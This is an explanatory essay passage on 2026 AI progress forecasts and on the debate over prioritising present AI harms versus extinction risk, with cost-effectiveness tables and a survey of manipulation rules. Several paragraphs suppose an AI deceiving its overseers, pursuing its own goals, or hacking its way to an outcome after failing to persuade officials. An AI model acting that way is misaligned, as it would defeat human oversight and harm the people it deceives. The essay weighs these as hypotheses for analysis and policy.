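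In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation into how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to 凤凰网, METR combined the company's results on many tests into a single score. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup by October 2026.

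Five days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a new set of dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly that progress is 90 per cent faster than before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, so AI adds about 70 per cent to the old rate.

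All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless progress is substantially and deliberately slowed. By this they mean that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

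These forecasts rest on an uncertain trend. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be too small to notice. METR's published report also omits the evidence for an important finding, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved considerably. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. At that time, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that METR's figures implied three months later. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high,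 and Lifland and colleagues say they have no firm explanation yet.

The group has also overestimated the speed of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. A reader might reasonably expect the new dates to slip by a year or two, which would still put them within five years.

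If the forecasts are even roughly right, the argument about takeover moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left. This changes only the expected date. METR's figures don't show whether a very capable AI would want to deceive people or what would happen if it did. Extinction within five years can therefore become more probable while the evidence that AI would cause it stays very weak.

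Shorter timelines also change which dangers matter most. Kasirzadeh set her story of accumulating harms in 2040, and distrust and dependence may need a decade or more to weaken a society as badly as she describes. If AI surpasses its makers in 2027, a takeover becomes the more urgent fear. Slow damage would still matter, mainly because a society that already distrusts its experts would have very little time to respond to their warnings.

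### Why capability might not lead quickly to catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would require three things, and the forecasts mostly concern the first, the AI's abilities. They are an incomplete guide even to those, because most of the tests behind METR's score have clear goals and checkable answers. Such tests provide little evidence about open-ended tasks, such as keeping hundreds of people deceived for months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see AI lagging on open-ended tasks.

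The AI would also need a tendency to use its abilities against people. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and Hubinger says that nobody has solved the problem for superintelligence. These are serious warnings from people close to the work. But not knowing how to make a system safe is different from having evidence that it will act against its makers, and there is little direct evidence that today's models have lasting goals.

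How much opportunity an AI has depends largely on people's decisions. A company can decide whether an AI may run code without approval, spend money or write to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues point out that competition may push companies to loosen these limits, and the companies that automate their research first will have the strongest reasons to do so. A government or an industry could also slow AI development, but the forecasts for 2027 explicitly assume that this won't happen.

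AI would still need human maintainers in 2027. Lifland and colleagues describe their more advanced milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which does not include mining copper or repairing power lines.

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the new dates. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people both raise their estimate of the chance that extremely capable AI will arrive within five years from 20 to 80 per cent. One thinks such an AI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction in that time, and the other thinks 0.1 per cent.

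| | Chance of extinction within five years, old dates | New dates |
|---|---|---|
| If capable AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction | 1% | 4% |
| If capable AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Both people should now be four times as worried as before, but they still differ by a factor of 50. More measurements of how fast AI is improving would not bring them closer. For that, they would need evidence about the other figure, such as whether models pursue goals of their own from one task to the next, whether the staff overseeing them can tell when they are being misled, and how long an AI could keep running if people stopped helping it.

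## Whether present harms or extinction risk should come first

Two people could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about what to do first, because they hold different values. One might think that a government owes most to the people AI is already hurting, while the other might think that nothing matters as much as keeping humanity alive. The two sides also disagree about facts, such as whether talk of extinction draws attention away from today's victims and whether anyone knows how to make extinction less likely.

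### The case for present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful AI, which more than 2,000 people signed. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They listed people they thought should have a say: immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering what chatbots produce, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

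These victims are identifiable. An investigator can ask a content moderator what happened to her, a court can award her compensation, and a researcher can check a year later whether new rules have helped. Nobody can do any of this for a catastrophe that has not happened. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, adds wrongful arrests, wage theft, housing discrimination and deepfake pornography to the list of present harms.

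They also think that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because warning of all-powerful machines makes a company's product sound impressive and keeps regulators busy with imaginary scenarios. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", and later that year executives made voluntary commitments to President Biden that Hanna and Bender call toothless. Bender was still as critical in January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* quoted her as saying that what companies mean by "AI" is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

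In the paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics, including transhumanism and longtermism. That history might explain why some rich people fund this work, but it cannot show whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

Gebru and colleagues say that describing AI as a powerful mind lures people into trusting it uncritically and takes the blame off the companies that build it. Their point about blame is a good one. If they are also right about trust, warnings about manipulative AI could make people easier to manipulate. That is doubtful, because in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, telling people that AI might have motives to manipulate them halved its political influence over them.

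Hanna and Bender also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. Those claims now look wrong. But when police arrest a woman because of a faulty face match, she is harmed no matter how capable the software is.

### The case for preventing extinction

Because extinction is irreversible, societies cannot wait for the first disaster and learn from it, as they usually do with a new technology. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence than we would normally demand, although it does not determine how much weaker.

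The number of lives at stake is the other main reason. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and longtermists also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. That makes room for 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, or ten million billion. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives:

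10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

Toby Ord shares the concern for future generations, but in *The Precipice* he also appeals to past ones. He argues that each generation inherits what thousands of earlier ones built, and that the last generation would fail them as well as the descendants it could have had.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One objection is that the effects of most actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some outcomes are "persistent states", which last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and permanent rule by an AI, or by a dictator with an AI police force, would be another.

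Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with spending on bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If there are 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the lowest of their three estimates, every $100 saves 100 lives on average, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Their main estimate of future lives, which allows for settling space and for conscious machines, is ten billion times larger. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figures for AI.

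### Thorstad's objections to the large numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts most of the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He points out that humanity faces the risk of extinction again in every century. Preventing a catastrophe this century secures the next billion years only if humanity also survives the ten million centuries that follow. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent a century, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of surviving the next ten centuries. Achieving Bostrom's tiny reduction in total risk would therefore require cutting the risk per century enormously.

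Thorstad's second objection is that longtermists overlook other dangers. Preventing one kind of catastrophe does less for the future if humanity is likely to die out from another cause. A published estimate put the cost of defences against engineered disease at between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad recalculated it with a 20 per cent risk of extinction from all causes in every century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. He also doubts that the future population will be as large as longtermists assume.

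In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, and that we can halve the risk in this one only. The paper shows that, under these assumptions, believing the risk is high does not strengthen the longtermist case.

| Risk in each century | Extra chance of surviving this century | Average future if we survive it, counting this century | Value gained |
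|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 pp | 5 centuries | Half a century |
| 2% | 1 pp | 50 centuries | Half a century |
| 0.2% | 0.1 pp | 500 centuries | Half a century |

When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we would save is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. If later centuries are no better or more populous than this one, the gain from reducing the risk can't exceed the value of one century. The gain is larger if they are, but at a 20 per cent risk it stays far from astronomical unless they improve very quickly.

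Longtermists can reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level. If it fell to 0.1 per cent a century, humanity would survive for about a thousand centuries on average. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for the hypothesis. But *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that it would be overconfident to treat long-term survival as almost impossible. Even a 10 per cent chance of the risk falling to 0.1 per cent a century gives an average future of about 100 centuries. Thorstad's strongest results against the longtermist case therefore depend on confidence that the danger will last, which is also hard to justify.

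The table applies these arguments to Greaves and MacAskill's example of spending $1 billion on AI safety. It assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that each future century would contain 10 billion lives.

| Whose lives count | Average number of lives saved | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk in every century | 500,000 | $2,000 |
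| Future people too, with a 1% risk in every century | 10 million | $100 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives | 1 billion | $1 |
| For comparison: $1 billion spent on bednets | 250,000 | $4,000 |

If only people alive today count, bednets do about three times as much good as AI safety. If future people count too, AI safety does more good, but on Thorstad's pessimistic assumptions the factor is two instead of 4,000. The result for people alive today is very sensitive to the assumed 0.1 per cent risk, which Greaves and MacAskill call highly conservative. If the risk were 1 per cent, AI safety would save a living person for $1,250, making it more cost-effective than bednets even without counting future generations.

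### Concern about extinction without longtermism

A 1 per cent chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. If many worlds like ours faced the same risk, an average of 80 million people would die in each, although any one world would lose either everyone or nobody. A one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. These numbers count only people alive today, so they are worrying even without considering future generations.

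But they don't tell us what to spend money on, because an action can only be worth the part of the risk it removes.

| Action | Risk before | Risk after | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project that halves a large risk | 1% | 0.5% | 40 million |
| A project that barely affects a large risk | 1% | 0.9999% | 8,000 |
| A project that removes a tiny risk | 1 in a million | 0 | 8,000 |
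| A project that does nothing | 1% | 1% | 0 |

A chatbot safeguard that was certain to prevent 10,000 suicides would do more good than the last three projects. Someone who argues that extinction must come first because it is so terrible is using the second column of the table and ignoring the last.

A risk can be large even when a particular defence would do little to reduce it, and this matters particularly for manipulation. Suppose a government trains its officials to resist persuasion by AI. If an AI that failed to persuade them would hack its way to the same result, the training would lower the risk of extinction very little, even if the AI would have preferred persuasion. The training might still be worthwhile if it stopped fraud.

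Governments already use this kind of reasoning for road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that precautions against all three would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

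American agencies value such savings by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the precautions are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year, because the benefits come later than the costs, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. The precautions therefore pass the test even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

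Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in ordinary cost-benefit analysis over the longtermist argument, which would demand too much of people. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government ought to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove a government that did. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only for what is roughly in their own interest, and Shulman and Thornley think this would still reduce existential risk by almost as much.

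However, the assumed cut of 0.1 points is a judgement, and most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. On the same figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that any particular programme would achieve it. Passing the test also shows only that the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophe than it does, not that extinction should come first. The same test could justify spending more on today's victims.

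### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. The complaint depends on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New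 York Times* so that only the content would differ.

People who read about extinction became more likely to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of 10. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. On balance, the evidence suggests that the warnings don't distract people, at least when they have just read a few headlines.

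A more basic limit of the study is that participants did not have to choose between dangers. They could rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to pick. Nor did the study measure how years of such headlines affect funding, newsrooms or regulators, a gap that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Hanna and Bender's complaint is mostly about regulators and companies, so the study does not refute it.

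*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines that complaint. The complaint holds only if talk of extinction caused the investment in AI, the prominence of technology executives or the neglect of present harms, and each may have a simpler cause. For instance, the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. But executives who argue for self-regulation could still distract from present harms, whatever made them prominent.

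Talking about present harms may also help people who fear extinction raise public concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

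### Whether the same rules can serve both aims

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing people into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher warned in 2023 that the quarrel could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. The two camps already share some common ground. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, and their demand that companies document how they build their models would also help people who fear losing control of AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* suggests that present harms may make existential risks worse, which is another reason to cooperate, but it presents its analysis as only a first step.

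Existing rules on manipulation show how far the overlap goes.

| Rule or policy | What it does | State |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Commits developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but the Act lets the Commission enforce the duties behind it from August 2026 |
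| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Sets a threshold for models that could manipulate people in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm | Threshold added in September 2025 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No longer tracks persuasion among its risks of severe harm | Changed in April 2025 |
| New York's law on AI companions | Requires a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion is not human | In force since November 2025 |
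| California's companion chatbot law | Has similar requirements, adds reminders for minors to take breaks, and lets injured users sue | In force since January 2026; annual reports to the state begin in July 2027 |

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so it could apply to a companion app whose makers never set out to exploit anyone. But loneliness and grief are not on its list of vulnerabilities. A court would have to decide whether loneliness counts as a "social situation", which is on the list, and the Act's examples of that are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. The Act also exempts military uses and most research and testing before release. It would not cover an army's propaganda swarm, and it might not cover an AI that deceived its developer's staff before it was put into use. Those cases matter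 most to people who fear a lasting tyranny or an AI takeover.

The code of practice comes closest to serving both aims. It covers attempts to manipulate both large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. Testing whether a model can mislead an executive about a merger would also provide evidence of whether it could mislead that executive about its own safety. Its main weakness is that companies can decline to sign, as Meta did.

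OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion within five months. OpenAI limited the dangers listed in its framework to those that could kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, among other conditions. It treated persuasion as an ordinary harm, to be handled by its rules of use, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind set a threshold for persuasion because it treats it as a possible route to disaster, but that threshold would not apply when a chatbot harms a single user. OpenAI's decision looks harder to defend now that AI has out-argued champion debaters, since its framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company must add safeguards.

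The laws on AI companions almost entirely address present harms. A plan for responding to suicidal users may save lives, but it does not noticeably change the risk of extinction. Reminders that the user is talking to an AI may not do much to reduce either present harms or extinction risk, because people in experiments found AI messages about as persuasive when they knew a machine had written them.

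### Where the two aims compete

Even measures that serve both aims equally well need staff, and a company's safety team has a limited number of people. Engineers who spend a month making crisis alerts reach parents faster can't spend that month testing whether a model deceives its overseers. More money for both kinds of work would reduce this competition, and AI companies choose how much of their budget goes to safety.

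Some measures reduce one kind of harm but worsen the other. For example, a government might license only a few companies to build dangerous models, to keep them from people who would misuse them. That could reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, but it would also concentrate power among a few people, one of the three harms that Gebru and colleagues criticized the pause letter for leaving out. Releasing models freely would spread that power but make misuse harder to stop.

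Monitoring private conversations creates a similar conflict. A company that reads them closely might identify both a suicidal teenager and a man planning a massacre. It would also build a detailed record of its users' weaknesses, which a thief, a government or the AI itself could exploit.

Other spending addresses only present harms or only extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, which would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe but do little for most people alive today. They suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public that refuges are worth having, and that governments fund them only as far as the public is willing to pay. Compensation for fraud victims, by contrast, does nothing to prevent extinction, but the victims are owed it anyway.
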